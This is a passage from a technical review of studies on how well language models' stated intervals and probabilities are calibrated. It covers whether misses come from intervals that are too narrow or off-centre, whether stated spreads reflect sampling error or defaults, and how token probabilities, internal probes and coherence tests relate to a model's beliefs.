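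One of their questions was about the shortfall in the supply of silver in 2025, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. A 90% interval from 100 to 200 million would score ln 2, or 0.69. An interval from 130 to 160 million would score 2.21, with 0.21 for its width and 2.00 as the penalty for missing by about 10%. Neither score would change if all the quantities of silver were a thousand times larger.

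Taking logarithms keeps the score proper because it doesn't change the order of the values, so the 5% quantile of a quantity becomes the 5% quantile of its logarithm. But the method works only for positive quantities, which rules out correlations. It also treats all errors as ratios. If a model's 90% interval for a disease rate starts at 1% and the true rate is 0.1%, the penalty is 46. The penalty is the same if its interval for a city's population starts at 10 million and the true population is 1 million.

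## Whether intervals miss because they are narrow or off-centre

Coverage can be low because the intervals are too narrow, or because the guesses at their centres are nearly all too high or nearly all too low, even when the widths are sensible. Researchers who find low coverage usually attribute it to narrow intervals and call the model overconfident. Identifying the cause shows whether the intervals need to be widened or moved.

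### Two faults with the same coverage

Suppose two models both state a standard deviation of 0.1 for every correlation, so their 95% intervals extend 0.196 on either side of the guess. One model's guesses are right on average, but its intervals are too narrow because its errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The other model's errors have the stated standard deviation of 0.1, but its intervals are off-centre because the true correlations are on average 0.2 higher than its guesses. The narrow intervals contain the truth 48.6% of the time and the off-centre ones 48.4%, so coverage alone doesn't show which problem a model has.

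Scaled errors can. A scaled error is the distance from the guess to the truth, measured in stated spreads:

$$z_i=\frac{r_i-\hat{r}_i}{\sigma_i}$$

If a model gives only a 95% interval, its width divided by 3.92 can serve as the spread. Let $b$ be the average of the scaled errors and $k$ their standard deviation. A well-calibrated model has $b=0$ and $k=1$. A value of $b$ far from zero means that the guesses lean one way, and a value of $k$ above 1 means that the stated spread is too small. If the errors follow a bell curve,

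$$\text{Coverage}=\Phi\left(\frac{1.96-b}{k}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{-1.96-b}{k}\right)$$

| | Narrow model | Shifted model |
|---|---|---|
| Average scaled error, $b$ | 0 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of scaled errors, $k$ | 3 | 1 |
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 18% | 9% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 49% | 48% |
| Coverage of 99% intervals | 61% | 72% |
| Misses of 95% intervals with the truth above | Half | Nearly all |

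*Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning* (2026), a statistics paper, uses a similar expression to split the coverage shortfall of an estimator's 95% intervals into parts due to width and bias. In its simulations, the predicted coverage is always within 0.4 percentage points of the actual coverage.

Widening the intervals until they reach 95% coverage doesn't show which fault caused the misses. Tripling the width fixes the narrow model's intervals. Making the shifted model's intervals 1.86 times as wide also gives 95% coverage, but adding 0.2 to every guess would have done so without widening them. Hobor and colleagues write that the success of a widening method in their study confirms that the models are systematically overconfident, but the method would have worked on shifted intervals too.

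The average scaled error can also hide a shift. If a model's guesses are two spreads too low for disease rates and two spreads too high for salaries, the average over both is zero, and the misses look as if they come only from intervals that are too narrow. Researchers therefore need to calculate the average separately for each kind of question.

### Coverage that hardly rises with the nominal level

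In October 2025, Epstein and colleagues published a test of small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 500 order-of-magnitude questions from the Science Olympiad, a school science competition. The models gave intervals at several confidence levels. On average, their 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained it 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%, but with 500 questions, chance could easily explain those differences. Three open-weight models were also overconfident.

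Neither fault in the table above would keep coverage this flat, but the prompt may explain part of the pattern, because it required both ends of the interval to be whole powers of ten. Suppose a model's distribution is centred on 1,000, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. After rounding, 1,000 alone has 68% of the probability, and the three values 100, 1,000 and 10,000 together have 99.7%. The right interval is then 100 to 10,000 at all three levels, so giving the same interval each time isn't necessarily a mistake. But such an interval should almost always contain the answer, so rounding doesn't explain why a third of the intervals missed.

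The prompt also told models to give a single power of ten if they were confident enough in it. Such an interval has no width, so it misses if either the model or the answer key is off by one power of ten. The competition's answers are approximate.

Epstein and colleagues don't report how many answers fell above the intervals and how many below, so their results can't show whether the intervals were too narrow or off-centre. Their interval scores do indicate roughly how far off the misses were. At the 95% level, GPT-4o-mini scored 55.58, and the penalty for a miss is 40 times the answer's distance from the interval. If the score is measured in powers of ten, as the answers are, and the intervals were at most a few powers of ten wide, the 41% of answers that fell outside were on average about three powers of ten away. That average could come from many very large misses or a few enormous ones.

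Coverage improved greatly, to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels, when Epstein and colleagues built intervals from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities instead of asking for them in words. But the interval score at the 90% level worsened from 27.92 to 33.32, which suggests that the higher coverage came from much wider intervals. This is some evidence that the intervals stated in words were too narrow. Epstein and colleagues' explanation is that a model has access to only part of its distribution each time it answers.

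Qin and Andriushchenko found a milder version of the same pattern in larger models. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. All three models gave wider intervals at higher levels, but the gap between nominal level and coverage grew. The gap would have shrunk if the intervals had been too narrow by a constant factor or off-centre by a constant amount. For example, it would fall from 19 percentage points at the 80% level to 14 at the 95% level if errors were 1.5 times the stated spread, and from 20 to 12 if the guesses were all one spread too low. A growing gap means the models leave too little room for large errors, whatever the width of their intervals at lower levels.

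### Guesses that lean one way

Renda and colleagues, also in October 2025, provided the clearest evidence that stated distributions are shifted. Of their 178 statistics, 43 came from Glassdoor job listings, 61 from PitchBook's company finance data, and 74 from NHANES, a US health survey. Most were averages for groups chosen at random, such as adults with diabetes who take medication for depression, so the models were unlikely to have seen the exact figures in training.

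When each distribution was split into four equally likely parts, more than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest part for every family of models, which means the models tended to guess too high. For company finance, too many also fell in the highest part, so those distributions were too narrow as well as too high.

The stated spread was too small for finance and health but too large for jobs. In a bell curve, 80% of the probability is within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. For the best models, covering 80% of the true values took 1 to 2.5 stated standard deviations on either side of the mean, depending on the domain. If the guesses were right on average, typical errors would have been 0.8 to 2 times the stated spread.

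The models guessed too high in the jobs data but were still underconfident there, because a wide interval can contain the true value even when it is off-centre. For example, if the true values are on average one stated standard deviation below the guesses, and the errors vary around that average with a standard deviation half as large, 95% intervals contain the truth 97% of the time. Good coverage therefore doesn't show that guesses are unbiased.

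The jobs result also rests on less evidence than 43 independent questions would provide. One of the statistics describes the whole dataset, and the other 42 appear to be versions of it for narrower groups of jobs, so a model that overestimates pay in general would get most of them wrong in the same direction.

In April 2026, Hobor and colleagues reported much lower coverage on 400 population statistics, 100 from each of four datasets, which covered personality, US health, health in different countries, and jobs. Between 9% and 44% of the 95% intervals contained the true value, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

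Some of this shortfall is certainly because the intervals are off-centre. For percentages from the US health survey, the median guess was 18.0% and the median true value was 40.3%. An interval centred on 18% has to be about 45 percentage points wide to reach 40%, and an interval that wide gives very little information. Hobor and colleagues suggest that the models default to low percentages when they are uncertain about health.

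They support this by comparing the models with a program that always guesses 50%. The models came closer to the truth for 97.5% of conditions that affect less than a fifth of people, but for only 57.8% of those that affect more than half. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that always guessed 18% would also come closer than the 50% program for all of the rarer conditions and none of the common ones. The difference between the two medians is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on sorting the questions by their answers.

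Renda and colleagues used the same health survey and found that models guessed too high. Both results can be right because Renda and colleagues' questions included averages such as body weight and cholesterol, while the 22-point gap concerns the share of people with some condition or habit. Averaging over both kinds of question could make the guesses look unbiased.

Inaccurate guesses also matter in Hobor and colleagues' other results. Claude Haiku 4.5's intervals contained 9.5% of the true values, and its median error was about 90% of the true value. Intervals centred on its guesses would typically have had to extend about 90% of the true value in each direction to contain even half of the true values. Its intervals were far too narrow for such errors, but widening them enough to reach 95% coverage would have made them nearly useless.

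### Wide intervals that still miss

Narrowness seems unlikely to explain why a wide interval misses. Two studies report wide intervals that missed, but the evidence in both has problems.

In another study from April 2026, Qin and Andriushchenko drew 1,000 forecasting questions from news published between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage for 90% intervals, at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, at 61.5%.

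Qin and Andriushchenko conclude from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 68.0% coverage and poor interval score that its intervals were wide but still missed. A poor interval score doesn't show that the intervals were wide, because the score also includes a penalty for each miss. With background information, no search tool and medium reasoning effort, Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.12 and missed 28.7% of the answers. If the upper ends of its intervals were typically three times the lower ends, width would account for only 1.1 of the 8.12 points. The rest would come from misses, with the missed answers outside the interval by a factor of 3.4 on a geometric average. For width to account for half of the score, the upper ends would have to be nearly 60 times the lower ends. Sonnet 4.5's score therefore mostly reflects how far away its misses were, which could be because its intervals were too narrow or because they were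 off-centre.

They also report that all the models gave wider intervals when their guesses were worse, which would suggest that the models can tell easy questions from hard ones. But they divided both the width and the error by the true value, which can create a link where none exists. Suppose a model states an interval from 8 to 12 for two questions, and the true values are 1 and 20. The relative width is 4 for the smaller value and 0.2 for the larger one, and the relative errors are 9 and 0.5. The interval seems wider where the error is larger, even though the model gave the same answer twice. Dividing by the interval's midpoint would avoid this problem.

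In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (February 2026) tested whether language models can predict how well an algorithm will perform. They ran four algorithms that try to work out from data which variables cause which, 100 times each on each of 13 datasets. Eight language models predicted ranges for four measures of performance, such as the share of an algorithm's proposed links that were correct. The ranges contained the true average only 15.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 39.4%.

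This "coverage" of 15.9% can't be compared with the other studies' figures, or read as a shortfall of 79 percentage points from a stated 95%, because most of the ranges had no nominal level. Venkatesh and colleagues averaged each model's answers to three prompts. In two, they asked for performance ranges without giving a probability. In the third, they asked what ranges would capture 95% of typical outcomes. That describes how much single runs vary, but they checked whether the range contained the average of 100 runs. A range that holds 95% of single runs should nearly always contain their average, so 15.9% is still a very poor result.

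Venkatesh and colleagues describe the models' ranges as wide because they were 8 to 27 times as wide as the confidence intervals calculated from the 100 runs. If these are ordinary confidence intervals for the average, they get narrower as the number of runs grows. With 10,000 runs they would be a tenth as wide, and the same ranges would look ten times wider by comparison. A range can therefore be much wider than the confidence interval and still be narrow compared with the model's error.

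Seven of the eight models also had lower coverage than ranges drawn at random, which contained the average 36.5% of the time. Random ranges do well on this measure because they are wide, averaging a third of the scale when both ends can fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The comparison suggests that the models' ranges were too narrow, but it doesn't show that they were less informative than random ones.

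Coverage was lower for invented datasets (11.7%) than for well-known ones (17.7%), although the ranges for invented datasets were more than twice as wide on average. This is only weak evidence that the ranges were misplaced, because the average width combines three scores between 0 and 1 with a count of wrong links. The count can be much larger in bigger networks, so it probably dominates the average.

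### Sorting the misses

In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) separated intervals that missed because they were too narrow from those that missed because they were off-centre. They generated artificial datasets with known causes and effects, and gave them to 12 models that could write and run code. In the tasks that matter here, the model had to estimate the size of an effect and give a 95% interval. Some datasets contained the relevant variables themselves, while others mostly contained noisy measurements of them.

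Overall, 39% of the intervals contained the true effect. Coverage fell from 79% with clean data to 29% with the noisiest. GPT-6 Astra, which made the fewest errors of all kinds in the study, had 46% coverage.

Leban and colleagues called an interval that missed the true value "centered too narrow" if both the estimate and the middle of the interval were close to that value, and "shifted" if the estimate was not.

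| Intervals | Number | Share of misses | Widening needed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, centred but too narrow | 984 | 72.5% | 2.7 times |
| Missed, shifted estimate | 371 | 27.3% | 7.1 times |
| Missed, interval off-centre from a good estimate | 3 | 0.2% | 2.0 times |
| Contained the true effect | 873 | | |

With clean data, all 15 misses were in the narrow group. With the noisiest data, 39% were shifted.

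The 72.5% is weaker evidence on this section's question than it looks, because the definition of "close" is very generous for small effects. In one task, the true effect was −0.121. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, one-seventh of the true effect, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. Leban and colleagues count this as a good estimate because they give it a relative error of only 0.09, which matches the error of 0.104 divided by 1 plus the size of the true effect, or 1.121. By that standard, any estimate between −0.40 and 0.16 would count as close, including some with the wrong sign.

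On the same task, however, the scaled error was large: the interval implies a spread of about 0.016, so the estimate was more than six spreads from the truth. The eight leading models all missed in every run, with nearly the same estimate, because noise in the measurements had made the effect look weaker than it was. Repeating the analysis would give the same wrong number, as expected with a shifted interval.

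One task doesn't show how many of the 984 intervals are like this, but it does mean that 72.5% is probably too high an estimate of the share of misses due to narrowness alone. A better estimate would come from averaging the scaled errors separately for each noise level, with their signs set so that weakened effects don't cancel out.

The 2,231 intervals also contain less information than their number suggests, because they come from at most 73 different tasks, which 12 models each attempted three times. GPT-6 Astra's 46% coverage is based on about 186 intervals from roughly 62 tasks. If its three attempts at a task usually succeed or fail together, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out 95% coverage, but not to rank models a few points apart. The result for clean data is based on only about 70 intervals.

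The models in this study also wrote programs to calculate their intervals from data, whereas those in the other studies stated theirs from memory. Leban and colleagues examined the programs behind the failures of eight models and found that 95% used one or both of two standard methods. These methods estimate how much a result would vary from sample to sample, but they don't automatically allow for a wrong analysis or a badly reconstructed noisy variable. Programs whose intervals contained the truth used the same methods about as often. So the intervals were often too narrow because the method left out a source of error, and their width may be a poor guide to what the model would have stated if asked for its own uncertainty.

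### Model size, reasoning effort and search

More capable models usually have better coverage. In Hobor and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 had 42.6% coverage and the smaller Haiku 4.5 had 9.5%. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly did better than their predecessors. Much of this improvement could come from better guesses. Opus 4.5's median error was about 23% of the true value, while Haiku's was 90%, and smaller errors raise coverage even if the intervals stay the same width.

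The studies disagree on the effect of reasoning effort. Hobor and colleagues found that models gave wider intervals when they reasoned for longer, but coverage didn't change significantly. Renda and colleagues found no important effect on the priors that models gave. In Qin and Andriushchenko's study, higher effort raised Opus 4.5's coverage from 65.4% to 72.6%, but changed it by less than 3 points for Sonnet 4.5 and by about 2 points for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Reasoning for longer may help more with forecasts, where a model has evidence to work through, than with statistics it can only recall.

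Findings on the effect of search differ even more. Qin and Andriushchenko found that access to news articles improved coverage, especially for weaker models. When Hobor and colleagues gave models web search, the guesses got worse overall. Search beat the model's unaided guess in only 39.8% of comparisons, and the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than doubled. The trial was small, with 25 questions from each dataset, and they reported the effect on accuracy but not on coverage. The type of question could explain the conflict. News articles contain information about recent events that a model can't have learned in training. Hobor and colleagues asked for statistics that nobody had published in that exact form, so a search might turn up a similar figure for a different group of people.

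Telling the model what coverage to aim for had a clearer effect. When Qin and Andriushchenko left the 90% target out of the prompt, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 73.6% to 67.0%.

There is little evidence on the newest models. The study by Leban and colleagues includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but only with calculated intervals. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, but measures their confidence in single answers. In one of its two test conditions, Fable 5 was close to calibrated on its most confident answers, with an average confidence of 94.5% and 94.8% of them right. GPT-5.6-sol was clearly overconfident on its own, with an average confidence of 98.5% and 82.9% right. These results don't show whether either model's intervals for an unknown number would be too narrow or off-centre.

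### How much of the shortfall is narrowness

The formula at the start of this section puts results at different nominal levels on one scale. The last two columns of the table show how large each fault would have to be to explain each result on its own.

| Study | Model | Nominal level | Coverage | Errors as a multiple of stated spread | Or shift, in stated spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Gemini 3.1 Pro (best) | 90% | 79.1% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
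| Qin and Andriushchenko | DeepSeek v3.2 (lowest) | 90% | 61.5% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Epstein and colleagues | Average | 99% | 65% | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Leban and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 46% | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Hobor and colleagues | Best result | 95% | 44% | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Hobor and colleagues | Lowest result | 95% | 9% | 17 | 3.3 |

The narrowness of a model's intervals can vary from one study to another. Claude Opus 4.5 was tested in two of these studies. Its 42.6% coverage on population statistics would require errors 3.5 times the stated spread, while its 69.7% coverage on forecasts (with background information and medium effort) would require errors only 1.6 times the stated spread. The forecasts came with useful context, and the questions were also worded differently. A model asked for a "95% confidence interval" for a survey percentage might give the survey's sampling error, which is small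 in a large survey.

Narrowness is probably the more common fault, but the evidence doesn't establish its exact share of misses. The best available figure is Leban and colleagues' 72.5%, which is probably too high and applies to intervals calculated by code. For distributions that models state from their own knowledge, Renda and colleagues found both faults, and the low guesses for US health percentages show that intervals can be far off-centre. The studies of order-of-magnitude questions and news forecasts don't report the direction of the misses. Calculating the average and standard deviation of the scaled errors for each type of question, using the answers already collected, could settle the matter.

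## Whether the stated spread is the model's own uncertainty

A model can state a standard deviation that doesn't describe how unsure it is. The figure might be a textbook default, or the answer to a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. Researchers who use sign accuracy, information content and coverage interpret the stated distribution as the model's belief about an unknown number. If it isn't, low coverage would come partly from a misunderstanding, which a clearer question might fix.

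### The answer of 0.1

When Gong and Castro Fernandez asked GPT-4o for a correlation and a standard deviation for each of the 2,096 column pairs, it gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 1,552 of them, or 74%. To test whether this answer depended on the columns, they made up 50 pairs of columns whose names were random strings. GPT-4o predicted a correlation of exactly zero for all 50 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for 46. Zero is a reasonable prediction, but a standard deviation of 0.1 is too small, because nobody could know how such columns are related. If the pairs had come from the study's benchmark, where the correlations are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the right standard deviation would have been about 0.58. GPT-4o's 95% intervals, from about −0.2 to 0.2, would have contained only a fifth of the true values.

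Gong and Castro Fernandez think GPT-4o was describing sampling error. If two quantities are unrelated and someone measures both in $n$ cases, the correlation in the sample will rarely be exactly zero. Over many such samples, its standard deviation is

$$\text{SD}(r)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

For a sample of 100, this is 1/√99, or about 0.1. GPT-4o gave 100 in all 50 cases when asked what sample size it was assuming.

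On this reading, the stated spread of 0.1 is how much a measured correlation would vary between samples if the true correlation were known. It leaves out the model's uncertainty about the true correlation. The paper's example is altitude and rainfall, which might have a correlation of 0.7 in the US and 0.6 in Germany. A model that doesn't know which country the data describe should allow for both, however large the sample is. Statisticians call variation between samples aleatoric uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty.

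A forecast of a measured correlation should include both the model's uncertainty about the true correlation and the sampling error in the measurement, and their variances add. GPT-4o's typical error on the benchmark was roughly 0.33, judging by its information content. Sampling error of 0.1 would account for only about 9% of the squared error, so a forecast that left out the model's own uncertainty would omit most of the variance.

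There is some evidence that GPT-4o was working from a sample of 100, but it is weak. The formula above applies only when the true correlation is zero. For a true correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation is roughly $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{n-1}$, which for a sample of 100 falls to 0.05 at a correlation of 0.7 and to 0.02 at 0.9. GPT-4o gave 0.1 for three-quarters of a benchmark with as many strong correlations as weak ones, so it probably wasn't calculating the sampling error for each pair. Its answer about the sample size isn't conclusive either, because 100 is a common round number and a model's explanation may not describe how it produced its answer.

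A better test would be to tell GPT-4o how many rows each table has. With 10,000 rows, the sampling error is 0.01. If the stated standard deviation fell to 0.01, the sampling explanation would be right. If it stayed at 0.1, that value would be only a default.

The prompt may have contributed to the problem. GPT-4o was asked to express its confidence in the prediction as a standard deviation, which for a correlation usually means its sampling error. But a clearer prompt may not be enough. Renda and colleagues warned their models against a similar mistake, confusing uncertainty about an average with variation between individuals, and the stated spreads for health and finance were still too small. GPT-4o's token probabilities for the correlations were also too narrow under the standard smoothing rule, although the prompt used to obtain them did not mention a standard deviation.

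### Hidden names in newer models

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, also hid variable names and got much wider distributions. They asked for priors on regression coefficients, which measure how much an outcome changes with one feature when the other features stay the same. They replaced the names with labels such as "feature_1" and removed the dataset description, with every quantity rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 then gave a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller Google model, gave means at or near zero and standard deviations mostly between 0.3 and 0.5.

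Claude's answer may be another default, even though it looks like a sign of ignorance. A normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is a common textbook prior, and the prompt used N(0,1) to describe the outcome variable. The answer was also wider than necessary, with a standard deviation two to four times the typical size of the actual coefficients. That size was about 0.53 in Zou and Liu's partly simulated data on Californian housing and about 0.27 in their diabetes data. Gemini's spread was closer to these values.

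The model, the quantity and the wording all differ from the GPT-4o test, so the contrast doesn't show that newer models interpret the question better. The quantity changed from a correlation, which must lie between −1 and 1, to a coefficient, which can fall outside that range. Zou and Liu also asked explicitly for a prior, which is harder to confuse with sampling error. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the original correlation prompt with meaningless names would separate the model's effect from that of the wording.

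Zou and Liu tested whether Gemini knew more than its zero means suggested. When they forbade a mean of zero, its answers followed a fixed pattern that depended on the order of the features, and the signs were right 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The zero means therefore seem to have reflected real ignorance, even if the spread was a convention.

### A slice of the distribution

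Epstein and colleagues explain narrow intervals differently. In their theory, the model has a reasonable distribution but uses only part of it each time it answers. They call this a perception tunnel.

Let $F$ be the full distribution that the model could infer from all the information it has. Each time someone asks the question, the model has access only to the slice of $F$ between the quantiles $I$ and $I+\beta$, and it treats that slice as the whole distribution. The share $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is fixed for each model and question, while $I$ is drawn uniformly from 0 to $1-\beta$ each time.

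Suppose $\beta$ is 0.7 and someone asks for a 90% interval. The model leaves out 5% of the slice at each end. If the slice starts at the bottom of $F$, the interval runs from the 3.5% quantile to the 66.5% quantile. If it finishes at the top, the interval runs from the 33.5% quantile to the 96.5% quantile. Either way, the interval holds 63% of the full distribution. In general, if $F$ is calibrated and the nominal level is $1-\alpha$,

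$$\text{Coverage}=\beta(1-\alpha)$$

An appendix to the paper gives the share of $F$ between the two ends as $(1-\alpha)/\beta$, which is presumably a misprint because it can be greater than 1.

As the nominal level approaches 100%, coverage approaches $\beta$ and goes no higher. This limit is the main reason to consider the theory, because GPT-4o-mini's coverage barely rose as the nominal level increased. The table compares the theory with a bell curve whose spread is too small by a constant factor. Both are set to match the observed coverage at the 90% level.

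| Nominal level | Slice of 70% | Errors 1.8 times the stated spread | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 29% | Not tested |
| 90% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 95% | 67% | 71% | 59% |
| 99% | 69% | 84% | 64% |

The slice theory fits better, but coverage alone can't distinguish it from the possibility that the model ignored the requested level and gave much the same interval each time.

Repeating the same question many times could help distinguish these explanations. The slice theory predicts that the intervals will vary between answers. In the example above, if $F$ is a bell curve, the lower end of the 90% interval would vary over a range of about 1.4 standard deviations. If the model is stating a sampling error or a default, the intervals should have nearly the same centre and width each time.

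The theory also implies a remedy. The position of the lower end within $F$ is equally likely to be anywhere from $\alpha\beta/2$ to $1-\beta+\alpha\beta/2$. The $\alpha/2$ quantile of these positions is

$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{2}+\frac{\alpha}{2}(1-\beta)=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

so $\beta$ cancels out. For a 90% interval, a researcher could ask the question many times, then take the 5% quantile of all the lower ends and the 95% quantile of all the upper ends. The result should approach the correct interval from the full distribution, however small the slices are. If the model is giving a default, pooling the answers will change very little. Epstein and colleagues prove this result, but their experiments don't test it.

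A second test would be to change the sample size mentioned in the prompt, which should change a stated sampling error but not the size of a slice. The two explanations may also apply to different questions. Estimating the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania involves no sample, so sampling error can't explain a narrow interval there.

Some evidence from Zou and Liu suggests that random slices are not a major source of error, at least for regression coefficients. If each answer came from a random slice, averaging many answers would cancel out the errors caused by the slices' positions. But averaging 20 priors from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with the real feature names, brought the centres no closer to the true values, so most of the error was the same in every answer.

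### Words and token probabilities

If the stated spread were simply the model's belief, different ways of obtaining it should give similar results. They often don't.

| Model and question | Nominal level | Coverage, stated in words | Coverage, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, orders of magnitude | 90% | 63% | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini, orders of magnitude | 95% | 59% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini, orders of magnitude | 99% | 64% | 90% |
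| GPT-4o, correlations | 95% | 49.1% | 59.9% |

The large differences for GPT-4o-mini don't come only from how Epstein and colleagues read the answer, because the prompts also differed. The prompt for the stated intervals allowed brief reasoning in a reply of up to 256 tokens, while the prompt for the token probabilities allowed only a whole number, so the model couldn't reason first.

Reasoning can narrow a distribution without making it more accurate. Suppose a model's reasoning leads it to 1,000 half the time and to 100,000 the other half, depending on an assumption it makes in the first line. Before it writes anything, its token probabilities could be split between the two answers. Once it has written the assumption, nearly all the probability goes to one answer, and the model states a narrow interval around it. Epstein and colleagues describe this effect in an appendix and measure it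 by how much the answer's entropy falls once the reasoning is fixed. On average, fixing the reasoning can't raise the entropy above its value over all possible lines of reasoning. The narrowing is justified only if the reasoning contains information about the true answer.

It isn't obvious which of these distributions is the model's own. Epstein and colleagues argue that a model's belief should include what it would have concluded on other runs. Otherwise, one could excuse any narrow interval as an honest report of what the model believed on a particular run.

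The wider distribution isn't fully calibrated either. The 99% intervals from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities missed 10% of the answers. If those probabilities represent the full distribution in the slice theory, then that distribution is too narrow at high confidence levels, and slicing can't be the only problem.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, explain why token probabilities and repeated samples may not measure belief. Both measure what a model is likely to write, whereas belief concerns which answer is true. A model could be unsure of a correlation and still write its best guess of 0.7 every time. A researcher who treats the spread of a model's answers as its uncertainty assumes that the distribution over what it writes is the same as its distribution over what is true. Matta and colleagues note that researchers usually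 make this assumption without stating it.

### Reading the spread from internal states

A model's internal activations might seem to offer a more direct view of its uncertainty. Piskorz and colleagues trained small networks, or probes, on activations from the last eight layers of Llama-2-7B, taken just before the model wrote the next number in a series. On artificial series, the probes' 90% intervals had coverage between 90.5% and 91.3%, depending on the scale of the numbers, and their 95% intervals between 95.4% and 96.1%.

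Piskorz and colleagues measured this coverage against 100 numbers that Llama-2-7B itself generated for each series, not against the true next value. The nearly perfect coverage therefore means that the probes can predict how much the model's answers will vary. If those answers were all close together and all wrong, the probes' coverage would still be good. Piskorz and colleagues compared the best guesses with the true values, but not the intervals. The average squared error of the probes' best guesses (0.0562) was almost the same as that of the model's average answer (0.0555).

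Even by this easier standard, how well the method works depends on the probes' training data. On real data such as airline passenger numbers, coverage at the 90% level was 88.5% when the training data included other series from the same datasets. It fell to 82.1% on new datasets, and to 67.7% when the probes were trained only on artificial series.

In the study, probes could recover the spread of 100 answers from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, which are essentially the same each time the model processes that prompt. So in this task, information about the whole range of answers was present before the model began writing. If random slices exist, they probably arise later, as the model writes its reasoning and commits to one line of thought. Researchers could find out how much of this information is lost in the stated answer by asking the same model to state intervals in words,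 then checking both those intervals and the probes' intervals against the true values.

### Beliefs that fit together

Matta and colleagues argue that a model's stated probabilities count as beliefs only if they are coherent as well as calibrated. Probabilities for related questions are coherent if they could all come from a single probability distribution. For example, a model's confidences in competing answers to the same question should add up to no more than 100%.

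One test used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model that answered each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times. After each answer, the model stated how likely that answer was to be right. Its confidences in the distinct answers to a question added up to about 600% on average. The model was nearly certain of whatever it had just written, even when it had written something else on another run. This resembles the narrowing effect of reasoning, but it applies to single answers rather than distributions over numbers.

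Matta and colleagues' best-known figure comes from two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where a certain director was born. They compared the model's confidence in the full question with its confidence in the second step alone, after giving it the correct country. They measured confidence as the share of the model's 16 answers that agreed with one another. The second step should be easier, but confidence in it was lower for 31% of the questions. When the model stated its confidence in words instead, the rate was only 4.9%, which they attribute to nearly all the scores being close to 100%.

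The 31% probably overstates the incoherence, because a coherent person could give the same pattern of answers. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the director was born in France, and so 90% sure that the answer is Paris. If the director was born in Bhutan, the second step is about the capital of Bhutan, which the person may be less sure of. Their confidence falls because they were wrong about the first step, not because their beliefs conflict. Chance also matters with only 16 answers. If the true rate of agreement were 80% for both questions, the full question would have the higher observed rate about 40% of the time.

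Coherence is easier to test for unknown numbers. If a model's 90% and 95% intervals come from the same distribution, and both leave equal probability in each tail, the 95% interval must contain the 90% interval, so coverage can't fall as the level rises. Yet GPT-4o-mini's coverage fell from 63% at the 90% level to 59% at the 95% level. If both figures cover the same 500 questions, the 95% interval failed to contain the 90% interval on at least about 15 of them, even allowing for rounding. The model gave the intervals in separate replies, so the drop could reflect random variation between runs, but the intervals still don't describe a single stable belief.

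### Whether choices match the stated probabilities

Another way to test a belief is to see whether it guides decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, asked them to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They tested four models or settings, including GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, on four medical problems, such as heart disease and fever in children.

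Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% probability of having a condition, and also decides whether to diagnose each one. If the 40% reflects all the model's information about their chances, the model should diagnose patients who have the condition no more often than those who don't. If it diagnoses them more often, its diagnoses must depend on information that the stated probability leaves out. Researchers can run this test without knowing how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm.

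All 16 combinations of model and medical problem failed a statistical version of this test, though many of the failures were mild. Yamin and colleagues also measured how much better they could predict a model's choices from its stated probability once they added the patient's true condition. The improvement ranged from zero to 23% and was statistically clear in 12 of the 16 cases. The two methods sometimes disagreed, which makes the finding that every combination failed less secure. For example, Llama 4 Scout's judgments about crying infants failed the first test by the most, but adding the true condition improved predictions of its choices by only 0.6%.

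The models did better on a simpler check. In 15 of the 16 cases, a higher stated probability never made a model significantly less likely to choose "yes" over "no". Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities can be a useful guide to a model's behaviour if researchers validate them for each model and task. They also found that the models whose choices best matched their probabilities weren't necessarily the most coherent.

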